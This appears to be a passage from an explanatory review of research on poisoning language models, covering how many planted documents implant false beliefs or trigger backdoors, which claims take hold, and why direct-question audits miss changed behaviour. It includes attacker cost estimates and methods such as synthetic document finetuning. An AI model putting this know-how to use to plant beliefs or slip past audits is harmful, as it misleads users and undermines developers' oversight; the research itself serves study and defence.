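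Poisoning a model's beliefs about obscure topics would be more like planting a backdoor. If the whole web has only 40 pages about a small company, a few hundred false documents could outnumber the true ones however large the dataset became. Many product comparisons may also be easy targets, since people seldom write about whether Citroën or Renault has better roadside assistance.

Real models don't simply copy frequencies, and true statements might have some advantage of their own. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested for this by training small models on 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, a slight advantage for the truth.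 When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the correct solution got 48.8%. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

Planted claims probably resemble the consistent errors more than the random ones. People who are honestly mistaken about the area of Texas give many different wrong numbers, while an attacker can repeat the same one. If the result carried over, a repeated falsehood would compete with the truth on equal terms, and how often each appeared in the training data would matter a great deal. But mathematical exercises are a poor stand-in for facts about the world, which other facts in the training data can support. In one variant of the experiment, Krestnikov also found that the correct solution had an advantage over a single consistent rule (55.6%), and could not explain why.

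The poisoned share of the training data does affect a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse models predict clean text as the poisoning rate rises, and finds that the damage approximately follows a power law, which shifts as training continues. But this is average damage across all text, and a model with excellent average scores could still be wrong about a single topic, such as Texas.

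### Count and share in the belief experiments

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a fixed number of documents can plant an untriggered belief at every model size, but Graf and colleagues' results allow a rough check. They trained larger models on more text, so the same poisoning rate gives a larger model more poison. Some pairs of runs have similar amounts of poison at very different rates. The token counts below are calculated from the model sizes and rates.

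| Model size | Poisoning rate | Poison tokens | Shift before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709M | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |

Runs with similar amounts of poison had similar shifts, although their poisoning rates differed tenfold. At the same rate of 0.01%, the shift was nearly twice as large in the 709M model as in the 65M model. This suggests that the shift depends more on the amount of poison than on its share of the training data. However, roughly half a million poisoned tokens produced a shift of +16.0 in the 150M model and only +11.2 in the 1.3B model. The models differ in size as well as in data, and a larger model may learn more from each example, which could hide some dilution by clean text. These are also brand comparisons, for which the training data may contain few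 competing statements.

Sutradhar and Roger varied the number of documents directly, though not in pretraining. They further trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about 40 false facts. Their measure of belief rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500. Returns also diminished quickly in Graf and colleagues' experiments. Since the further training used only these documents, the result doesn't show how many an attacker would need in a large pool of ordinary text.

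The estimate also depends on document length. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the vaccine articles averaged 500. Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500. Their 1.3B model shifted by 11.2 points after about 520,000 tokens of poison, or roughly 10,000 comments. At their estimated inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to attempt about 8 million pages to plant that many comments, compared with 190,000 pages for 250. The number of times a model encounters the poison may matter more than the length of each example, in which case fewer comments would be enough. Souly and colleagues suspect something similar, because their attack needed more examples when many of them appeared in the same training step.

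The table lists the experiments in which poison went into pretraining. "Points" are percentage points relative to an unpoisoned model.

| Study | Model | Poisoning rate | Claim type | Measure | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604M to 7B | 0.1%, apparently shared by 100 comparisons | Product preferences and false facts | How often the attacker's answer is more probable | Consistent increase, shown on a chart that ends at 25 points |
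| Graf and colleagues, labeled dialogues | 65M to 1.3B | 0.001% to 0.1%, all on one comparison | Product preferences | How often the model prefers the attacker's side | At 0.1%: +7.4 points at 65M, +2.6 at 1.3B |
| Graf and colleagues, unlabeled text | 65M to 1.3B | 0.1%, all on one comparison | Product preferences | How often the model prefers the attacker's side | +9.0 points at 65M, −0.3 at 1.3B |
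| Alber and colleagues | Trained on 100 billion tokens | 0.001% (2,000 articles) | Vaccine misinformation | Harmful content, which rose by 4.8% | None reported |
| Souly and colleagues | 600M to 13B | 0.00016% at 13B (250 documents) | None (gibberish after a trigger) | Rise in perplexity after the trigger | Not tested for this backdoor |

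## Which false claims take hold, and how deeply?

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers who want to compare many false claims usually take an existing model and train it further on false text. They can then see which facts are easiest to replace and whether the model does more than repeat a false claim. But the false text is far more concentrated in this training than an outsider is likely to achieve in a pretraining set.

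### True and false statements in competition

Churina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 facts, most of them common knowledge. The statements were written as social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news, forum comments and academic prose. Each fact had a false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France, and the team varied the share of statements that gave it. After about 12,000 training steps, they sorted the models' answers into correct, poisoned (the planted answer) and ambiguous (neither).

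| Share of statements that are false | Share of answers that are poisoned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the 7B model |

The paper's abstract puts the figure above 55% from a half upward, but the detailed results give the lower range shown here.

Ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35% at every level of poisoning, so the false statements replaced correct answers with poisoned ones rather than just making the models less sure. Among the unambiguous answers, the poisoned share was close to the share of false statements in the training text. With 10% false statements, the 3B model gave 8% poisoned answers and 64% correct ones, so 8 / (8 + 64), or about 11%, of its unambiguous answers were poisoned. With 50% false statements, the middle of each range (30% poisoned, 30% ambiguous) gives about 43%.

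This is fairly close to what the simple frequency model f / (f + t) predicts. The true answers presumably appeared many times in the models' original pretraining data, but that seems to have given them only a small advantage once new text contradicted them.

These percentages describe the balance between competing statements about the same topic. They are not poisoning rates, because the training text contained only statements about the 52 facts. In a collection of web pages, false statements could make up half of the text about one company and still be less than a millionth of the collection.

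### Sudden flips

Churina and colleagues found that preferences shifted toward the false answers in rapid switches after long stretches with little change, at both low and high levels of poisoning. When all the statements were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. The paper equates this with roughly 100,000 tokens, but its stated batch size implies 1,024 tokens per step, which makes about a million tokens in total, or 20,000 per fact.

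The flips may seem sudden partly because of the counting method. A fact counts as flipped when the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, so a gradual shift in probability looks like a jump when the two cross. The regular checkpoints were also more than a thousand steps apart, although the team added extra ones around the first flips.

The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to see where in the network the change happened. A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, each revising the result of the one before, and the logit lens converts the state at any layer into scores for the next word. In the 3B model trained only on false statements, the true and false answers had similar average scores through most of the 36 layers. The false answer pulled ahead in the last few layers and finished with a lead of 7.3. When half the training statements were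 false, the final lead was only 1.5. When asked which animal runs fastest, the poisoned model favored the cheetah until about layer 26 but ended up strongly favoring the tiger.

The team then tried activation patching. They ran a clean version and a poisoned version of the model on the same prompt, copied the clean version's internal state at one layer into the poisoned version, and let it finish its computation. If the true answer again scored higher than the false one, they counted the belief as rescued. Patching rescued up to 56.8% of poisoned beliefs and worked best in the late layers.

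Churina and colleagues take this as evidence that poisoning mainly disturbs the last stage of answering and leaves much of the earlier processing intact. They may be right, but patching is a weak test of that explanation. The late layers are closest to the output, so copying a late state carries over much of the clean model's finished answer. Patching should therefore work best there regardless of where the damage is.

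They also conclude that strongly poisoned beliefs are harder to rescue. This seems to conflict with the negative correlations they report between a belief's starting score and its gain from patching (−0.58 in the 0.5B model and −0.74 in the 3B model), which mean that the most poisoned beliefs tended to gain the most. Both could be true if those gains were large but still too small to put the true answer back ahead of the false one.

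The poisoned models could also justify their false answers. At 300 steps, a 7B model said that the atomic number of helium is 4 because it has 4 protons. The researchers had put the false answer in the prompt, though, and an unpoisoned model might also give reasons for a wrong answer it is told to explain. After more than 1,000 steps, the false answers usually remained, but the explanations stopped making sense. One model, asked to explain why Marseille is the capital of France, produced a post asking for tips on a long weekend there. Training for thousands of steps on 52 facts had evidently damaged more than the models' knowledge of those facts.

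### Obscure facts and small models

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, compared popular subjects with obscure ones. They chose ten pairs, each within a single field, such as the chipmakers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor, and judged popularity by search volume and Wikipedia page views. For each subject, they changed one detail (a date, a place or a name) the same way in every article and left everything else true. They then turned the articles into questions and answers, fine-tuned chat models on them and measured how much more often the models got that detail wrong.

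With 200 poisoned samples, the error rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose by 34.9 percentage points on popular subjects and 53.6 points on obscure ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores popular facts redundantly and links them to many related facts, so it still has some ways to reach the right answer after poisoning. Their evidence is that smaller models and compressed models made more errors after poisoning, which fits this explanation but could have other causes. They did not look for redundant copies directly.

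Churina and colleagues report that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialized ones, which looks like the opposite result. The two findings may not conflict, because this study measured the true answer's score relative to the false one's, and a score that starts high has further to fall. Most of the facts it tested were also general knowledge, so the models may have learned its specialized items better than the details of a minor chipmaker.

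Mixing in 49 or 99 times as much ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the overall pattern. Most of that text was presumably unrelated to the poisoned subjects, so this shows that unrelated text offers little protection. Whether adding text with the correct dates and names would have helped is still unclear from this result.

Repeating one error worked better than making many different ones. When poison made up 1% of the text, a single consistent change raised errors on popular subjects by about a third more than random errors scattered through the articles, and by about two-thirds more on obscure subjects. This agrees with Krestnikov's math experiments, in which consistent errors mostly competed better with the truth than random ones did.

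As with the vaccine misinformation, ordinary test scores barely changed. After 250 poisoned samples, the 8B model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 68.3 to 67.1. Peng and colleagues counted any wrong answer as an error, even if it did not match the planted detail. Their error figures therefore measure how easily models lose a fact, which is not quite the same as how easily they adopt a particular false one.

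### Documents from an invented world

A wrong answer to one question is weak evidence of belief depth, which Slocum and colleagues set out to measure. They begin synthetic document finetuning by describing, in several paragraphs, a world in which the false claim is true. The description includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, because the claim alone leaves too much unspecified. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description has to address the length of the year. A language model then proposes kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news stories and academic papers, and writes and revises many examples of each.

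The researchers trained an existing chat model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, on these documents as in pretraining. A typical run used 40,000 documents about one claim and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The study compared this method with two that need less compute, a persuasive prompt and a direct edit to the model's weights that replaces one association with another. The edits did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of a claim without making the model's answers about it consistent.

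### Baking at 450 °F

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model trained on the false baking temperature would use it without being asked about it. Besides the smart-oven code, they had the model build a web page with a sample recipe. They also asked about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, where the answer of a model that had absorbed the claim should account for hotter ovens.

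The researchers also tested less direct uses of the claim with Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few assumed quantities. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A second model classified each response as consistent with the false claim or with the truth, and the researchers left out responses that didn't clearly fit either.

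Trained models used all but the least plausible implanted claims in all three kinds of task. Models that had only read the claims in a prompt did the same, so using a claim in code or in an estimate isn't enough to show that a model believes it rather than going along with an instruction.

The trained and prompted models responded differently when the researchers challenged their answers. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false during finetuning and should answer from common sense and first principles. The trained models' answers changed only slightly, while the prompted models often went back to the true answer. In debates with a second model, the trained models often argued back with supporting details from the invented world.

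Sutradhar and Roger repeated many of these tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 10,000 documents for each of 25 claims. In one test, a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the claim. Models trained on the claim held to it more often than models given it in a prompt, even when the prompted models had been specially trained to accept whatever was in the prompt.

The beliefs also carried over into other languages. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on English documents and got the same results when they asked questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Churina and colleagues found weaker transfer, with more ambiguous answers in Russian than in English, possibly because their models were at most a tenth the size of Slocum's.

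### Does more thinking help?

Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of making a model think longer, and none consistently reduced its belief in the false claims implanted in it. They tested six claims on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contradicted other facts.

In one example about baking a cake, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350 °F is commonly recommended but still concluded 450 °F. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually toward the truth when the claim was blatantly false and toward the falsehood when it was more plausible.

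The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, which is short by current standards, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. They also point out that reasoning training may not have rewarded models for questioning their own beliefs, and that later training could do so.

Across several model families from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted claims stayed level or increased with size. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found that after training on 200 samples, errors rose over a third more in 7B and 8B models than in 70B and 72B ones on popular subjects, and over 60% more on obscure ones. The amount of training may explain the difference. A large model could be less affected by 200 short samples and still learn a claim more thoroughly than a small model from 40,000 documents. Nobody has varied model size and amount of training together with the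 same claims and the same measure.

### Plausibility

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four classes, according to how much of the model's existing knowledge stood in the way.

| Class | Example | What the claim contradicts | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data | Accepted, though often already plausible to the untrained model |
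| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event | Used in other tasks and kept under challenge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge | Mostly used and kept under challenge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history | Used in some tasks, often given up under scrutiny |

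The results for events after the training cutoff are hard to interpret because the researchers implanted the claim that surprising real events had not happened, which a model with no information would often guess anyway. Recent events are still an obvious target for an attacker, since the model has learned nothing that contradicts the false version.

The researchers used their own judgment to label claims egregious, so they also looked for a measure of plausibility from the model itself. The untrained model's ratings of each claim, from impossible to true, predicted the outcome only weakly. The probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted it much better, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. This figure is rough because it comes from 24 claims, but a developer could use the same measurement to decide which topics to watch.

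Plausibility also affected how much text it took to instill a belief. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents the subtle claims and the false past events had largely taken hold, as judged by direct questions, while belief in the egregious claims kept rising with more text. When the team reused 2,000 documents many times instead of writing 40,000 different ones, the more plausible claims were believed just as much, but belief in one egregious claim was 50% instead of 80%.

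These results seem to conflict with those of Churina and colleagues, who easily got small models to name Marseille as the capital of France, surely as blatant an error as a wrong law of gravity. One possible explanation is that the capital of France is a single association, in which another French city can easily replace Paris, while gravity is tied to orbits, tides and much other physics that a model can use when asked to check the claim. The tests also differed, in that Churina and colleagues mostly just asked for the answer, and models often gave the inverse cube law too when asked directly.

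### Consistency, credibility and warnings

To find out what makes the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set, full of contradictions, vague support for the claim and unfilled placeholders. They then had a model revise the documents to improve one quality at a time. Making them agree with the invented world and stating its content more directly each increased belief substantially. Making them more realistic had much less effect. When asked before training, the Llama model could identify many of the documents as synthetic, but it still learned the claims.

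The apparent authority of the sources made no clear difference when the team rewrote the documents to cite real and respected people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

False claims took hold more deeply when the documents were more varied. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using many different writing prompts barely affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the indirect tests. A model can apparently learn to state a claim from paraphrases of one text, but it needs to see the claim in many settings before it will use it in other tasks, such as preparing a bakery's budget.

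The result about authority bears on how models resolve contradictions in their training data. Slocum and colleagues cite work by Kang and Choi suggesting that models adopt the claim that appears more often, and work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggesting that models learn to favor sources that look trustworthy. The figures from Churina and colleagues fit the first explanation. Slocum and colleagues' experiment is only partial evidence against the second, because all of their documents about a claim agreed with one another. A respected name might still matter when some documents give 350 °F and others give 450 °F, and a planted claim on the web would usually face that kind of contradiction.

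The team put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the specific falsehoods. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even though the models recognized the documents as false when asked about them directly.

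Training did work when the conversations included an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suspect that this training changed how the model plays a role rather than how it normally answers.

The documents in this experiment asserted the claim from beginning to end beneath a short notice. They are closer to a satirical article with a small disclaimer, or a false post under a warning label, than to a fact-check, which argues against the claim throughout. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fact-checking articles spread the falsehoods they discuss.

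### Effects on other beliefs

If a model believes a false claim, we would expect some of its answers to related questions to change too. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Slocum and colleagues count this as a sign of depth. It would also help an attacker, since one planted claim can alter answers to questions the attacker never considered.

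Other changes look more like damage. Peng and colleagues planted an error about Nvidia but nothing about its rival AMD. When the error rate on the targeted Nvidia detail had risen by about 42 points, the error rate for AMD had risen by about 15 points. Errors planted about obscure companies spread much less. When the error rate on the target rose by about 65 points, the rate for neighboring subjects rose by less than 7.5 points. Planting errors about two popular rivals at once did more harm to each than attacking one alone. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the many links between popular subjects.

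Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false claim also lost much of their broader ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They tested this by asking the models whether things were real or fictional, using a mix of real things, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. The models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

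But further training can do harm even when the text is true. Churina and colleagues report that poisoning severely reduced scores on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. In the 3B models the score fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41. A 3B model trained for just as long on unpoisoned text lost about as much, 0.15 to 0.17. They describe the loss from unpoisoned text as modest and blame the poison for the rest, but in the 3B models there is almost no further loss to attribute to it. The 7B models lost more, up to 0.27, but the paper has no matching control for them.

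### From 40,000 documents to a few web pages

A run with 40,000 documents contains about 20 million tokens on one claim. That would be 0.002% of a trillion-token pretraining set, which is not an unrealistic poisoning rate, but an attacker would have difficulty getting the documents into the set. If the 0.13% inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments also applied here, the attacker would have to try to plant about 31 million pages. Belief began to appear at 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and even that many would take 1.5 million to 8 million attempts. Each document is also about ten times as long as the comments in that estimate.

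The attacker's documents would also be much further apart in the training data. In Slocum and colleagues' runs, every second document was about the claim, and probably few of the web pages in between contradicted it. In pretraining, tens of thousands of other documents would separate one planted document from the next, and for a subject like baking, many of them would give the correct temperature.

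The timing of the training also made false claims more likely to take hold in these experiments. Slocum and colleagues, like Peng and colleagues, trained models that had already been through post-training, so the false claim was the last thing the models learned. A claim planted in pretraining has to survive all later training, and a single round of fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference from Graf and colleagues' larger models. The Slocum and Peng experiments are therefore closer to a case in which false text enters a late, narrow stage of training, such as a company's own fine-tuning on documents about its field.

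The amount of text needed in one setting doesn't directly predict the amount needed in another. Peng and colleagues needed only 200 samples to disrupt a fact, and Churina and colleagues needed about 20,000 tokens per fact. Slocum and colleagues needed millions of tokens to create a belief that models would use and defend. These studies differ in model size, training method, type of claim and what counts as success. No published experiment seems to have planted a claim in pretraining, applied ordinary post-training and then tested how deeply the model held the belief. It is therefore unknown whether a planted preference that survives as a shift of two or three points would ever affect the code for an oven.

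## Do false beliefs change what a model does?

A false belief does more damage if a model acts on it than if the model only states it when asked. Slocum and colleagues found that claims implanted through thousands of varied documents also affected models' code and cost estimates. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu used short, repetitive false sentences instead. Their models almost always preferred the false answer to direct questions, but relatively few of the models' decisions changed. Some decisions also changed on topics where the models still answered direct questions correctly.

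### A guessing game with eight cards

In their most fully documented runs, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on short sentences about the capitals of 43 countries, with 465 true sentences per country. For each of 11 countries, they added 1,000 sentences naming a false capital, such as London for France. The truthful control received 1,000 extra true sentences in the same positions. The training text contained no examples of the game.

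Each board in the game has eight city cards, including the country's true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is in a certain group of cards, and a decoder then picks the card that best fits the answers. The decoder applies the same rule to every model, so a different pick can only come from different answers.

Three questions would identify one of eight cards if every answer were right. The other four questions allow for some wrong answers, much as error-correcting codes let a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. The table shows an invented board for France. Its other five cards are Berlin, Lisbon, Madrid, Oslo and Vienna.

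| Is the capital of France one of these? | Answer if Paris | Answer if London | Answer if Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lisbon, Madrid, Paris, Vienna | Yes | No | No |
| 2. London, Madrid, Rome, Vienna | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Oslo, Paris, Rome, Vienna | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Lisbon, London, Paris, Rome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Lisbon, Madrid, Oslo, Rome | No | No | Yes |
| 6. London, Madrid, Oslo, Paris | Yes | Yes | No |
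| 7. Lisbon, London, Oslo, Vienna | No | Yes | No |

Paris and London have different answers to questions 1, 2, 3 and 7. The groups are arranged so that any two cards on the board differ on exactly four questions. Suppose a model answers as if the capital is Paris but gets question 1 wrong. Its answers differ from the Paris column in one place and from every other card's column in at least three, so the decoder still picks Paris.

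The decoder picks London outright only if the model gives London's answer to at least three of the four questions that separate the two cities. If the model gives London's answer only to questions 1 and 2, and also wrongly answers yes to question 5, its answers are closest to Rome, even though Rome was never given as the capital of France in either the true or the false sentences. Tian and Rizoiu therefore report how often the decoder picks the false capital separately from how often it picks the true one.

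### What happened in eight models

The researchers ran the game on eight open models, with five training runs for each. All figures in the table are averages, in percent. For the direct question, the researchers compared the model's scores for the true and false capitals.

| Model | Poisoned model prefers false capital on direct question | False picks in game, control → poisoned | Correct picks in game, control → poisoned |
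|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

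On direct questions, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, false picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the control, and accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Because of this audit gap, someone who tested these models only with direct questions would greatly overestimate how often the false capital determines their picks in the game.

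The smallest increases are hard to distinguish from noise. In Qwen3.5-9B, false picks rose by 2.4 points, but the standard deviation across the five poisoned runs was 3.4. The evidence is stronger for the two smallest Qwen models, because Tian and Rizoiu also compared them with a second truthful control from a different training run. The poisoned models made more false picks than either control in all 12 comparisons.

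Adding more false sentences didn't close the gap. With 4,000 per country, the six models tested still picked the false capital on only 5.3% to 19.6% of boards.

Tian and Rizoiu report that accuracy fell by more than false picks rose. This is true of seven models, but in four of them the difference is 1.5 points or less. It is large only in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and especially Gemma, whose accuracy fell by 26.4 points while its false picks rose by 10.3.

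Much of Gemma's loss may have little to do with the false capitals. In a separate run with 128 false sentences per country, Gemma's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 73.7% on questions that separate the true capital from the false one. It fell further, from 89.3% to 70.2%, on questions that put both cities in the same group. The right answer to those questions is the same whichever city the model takes to be the capital, so the training seems to have damaged Gemma's general ability to answer this type of question. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy changed as one would expect from a changed belief, falling from 84.0% to 78.6% on the separating questions and rising from 82.9% to 87.0% on the others.

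### Where the false capital drops out

The decoder's redundancy explains part of the gap, since it corrects isolated wrong answers, but most of the drop comes before decoding. Qwen2.5-0.5B preferred the false capital every time in a direct comparison with the true one, and 94.5% of the time when choosing among eight cities. On a single question that separated the two capitals, its answer matched the false one on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls. The decoder then reduced the rate to 21.3%. The false capital lost most of its effect when the task changed from naming the capital to saying which group it belongs to.

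The game combines a model's answers to indirect questions using a rule, so calling the result a "decision" slightly overstates what it measures. Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models to write a decision directly, as A or B. After truthful training, Llama-3.1-8B repeated a passage of its background text on all 768 of these prompts, and Gemma did the same on 271. Because these truthfully trained controls failed so often, this test could not show what effect the false sentences had.

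The training data also contained far more false text than an outsider could get into pretraining. In the two smallest Qwen models, false text made up about 21% of the training tokens with 500 false sentences per country and 35% with 1,000. The game shows that a model can learn a false answer thoroughly and still seldom use it, but it is therefore weak evidence of how much poison would be needed to change decisions in practice.

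### Facts that pass the direct question

Asking a model directly can also miss an effect. When each country had 500 false sentences and 465 true ones, about half of the facts flipped. At each of the two smallest Qwen sizes, the poisoned models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs), so an audit based on direct questions would pass those cases.

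The researchers then counted how often in the game the control model picked the true card and the poisoned model picked the false one. Two truthfully trained models also sometimes disagree, so the researchers subtracted the rate of that disagreement. The resulting figures are percentage points of all boards, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Facts that passed the direct question | Facts that failed it |
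|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.1 (2.0 to 9.9) | 6.6 (2.5 to 11.3) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8 (0.8 to 5.3) | 0.9 (0.0 to 2.0) |

Facts that passed the audit shifted the game at least about as much as facts that failed it. The intervals are wide and reflect variation between countries rather than between training runs, so the audit's direct question might still be somewhat informative. But passing it clearly didn't mean that a fact was unaffected.

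The likely reason is that poisoning can shrink the true answer's lead without reversing it. If that were the whole explanation, an auditor could find changed decisions by measuring the lead instead of only checking which answer ranks first. Tian and Rizoiu later tested whether countries with a weaker lead for the true capital also had more changed picks. The rank correlations ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across settings, with no consistent direction. Each was based on only 11 countries, and at the higher dose every fact had already flipped, so a relationship could exist without showing up here. For now, nobody has a direct question that reliably shows which decisions have changed.

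### Stating a fact and using it

Researchers who edit models' knowledge to update facts, rather than corrupt them, had run into the same problem. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edited models on multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. With one editing method, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of them correctly using the original facts.

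Fine-tuning, which is closer to what a poisoner relies on, has the same weakness. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained six models on new biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required chaining two of them.

Models that fail to use a new fact don't necessarily go back to the old one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) sorted samples of 200 failures by type in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. In every sample, at least 68% were refusals, new wrong answers or unrelated text, and the rest were the answer from before the edit. Similarly, on some boards in the game, a poisoned model's answers led to neither the true nor the false capital.

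*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model can state a new fact but fail to reason from it. Suppose a model has learned that a woman is now a citizen of Japan and is asked for her country's head of state. The model has to work out the country internally and then use it to find the head of state. Shi found that this second step takes in the country from the network's middle layers onward, while fine-tuning mostly changes what happens near the output. The model can therefore say "Japan" when asked for her country, while the second step still uses her old one.

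Shi tested this by replacing the model's internal state at the point where the question refers to the country with the state the original model has when it reads the new country's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from less than 30% to about 55% with no further training. Churina and colleagues' results are consistent with the same explanation, since their poisoned models' false answers overtook the true ones only in the last few layers. A question about groups of cards also requires the model to work out the capital without stating it, so the same mechanism could explain the game results, but nobody has examined the game models' internal states to check.

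If this is right, a false belief should affect the model's answer more when the model writes down the intermediate step. Tian and Rizoiu found some evidence of that. They taught one model that the capital of Chile is Berlin, then asked it which currency is used in Chile's capital. When the model gave only the currency, it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro.

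Across 231 such questions to three poisoned models, the answer fitted the false city 63 times when the model named the capital first and once when it answered directly. Only four questions, all from one model, met the researchers' strict checks that the model knew all the necessary facts. A model can also answer "Chilean peso" from the country alone, without identifying its capital, so the direct answers don't show that it had resisted the false belief. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that step-by-step reasoning protects against planted facts, since it may lead the model to use them.

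The variety of the training text probably matters too. The game models learned from five sentence templates, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that models used a claim in more tasks when the documents about it were more varied. An attacker may therefore need a varied set of articles, rather than repetitions of the claim, to produce a model that acts on the claim as well as reciting it.

### Would stronger models act on what they say?

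Seven of the eight game models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and more capable models may be more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this without poisoning. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the hidden-role game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked for several probability estimates and several decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

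The researchers inferred a single number for the model's degree of belief about each case from its probability estimates, and used that number to predict its decisions. They also inferred the number from the decisions and used it to predict the probability estimates. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

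If planted beliefs work the same way, direct questions would be a better audit of a strong model than of a weak one, but a planted belief would also do more damage in the strong model. The comparison is uncertain because Smolin and Wilder's models formed their beliefs from information in the prompt, not from a few thousand sentences of further training. The game results also cast doubt on it, because strong general ability doesn't seem to guarantee that a model uses a newly learned falsehood. Qwen3.5-9B had the most accurate control of the eight models, and after poisoning it preferred the false capital on 99.6% of direct questions but picked it on only 2.7% of boards.

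### The bushfire posts

The game uses invented errors, so Tian and Rizoiu also studied real Facebook posts that misreported legal action against 183 people in New South Wales as 183 arrests for arson. The police figure covered everything from cautions to criminal charges. According to CNN (2020), it included 53 people who had allegedly broken a total fire ban and 47 accused of dropping a lit cigarette or match. Only 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. The claim also spread on Twitter, where Donald Trump Jr. put the number of alleged arsonists arrested at more than 180, according to *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?*, a fact-check by the Australian news agency AAP.

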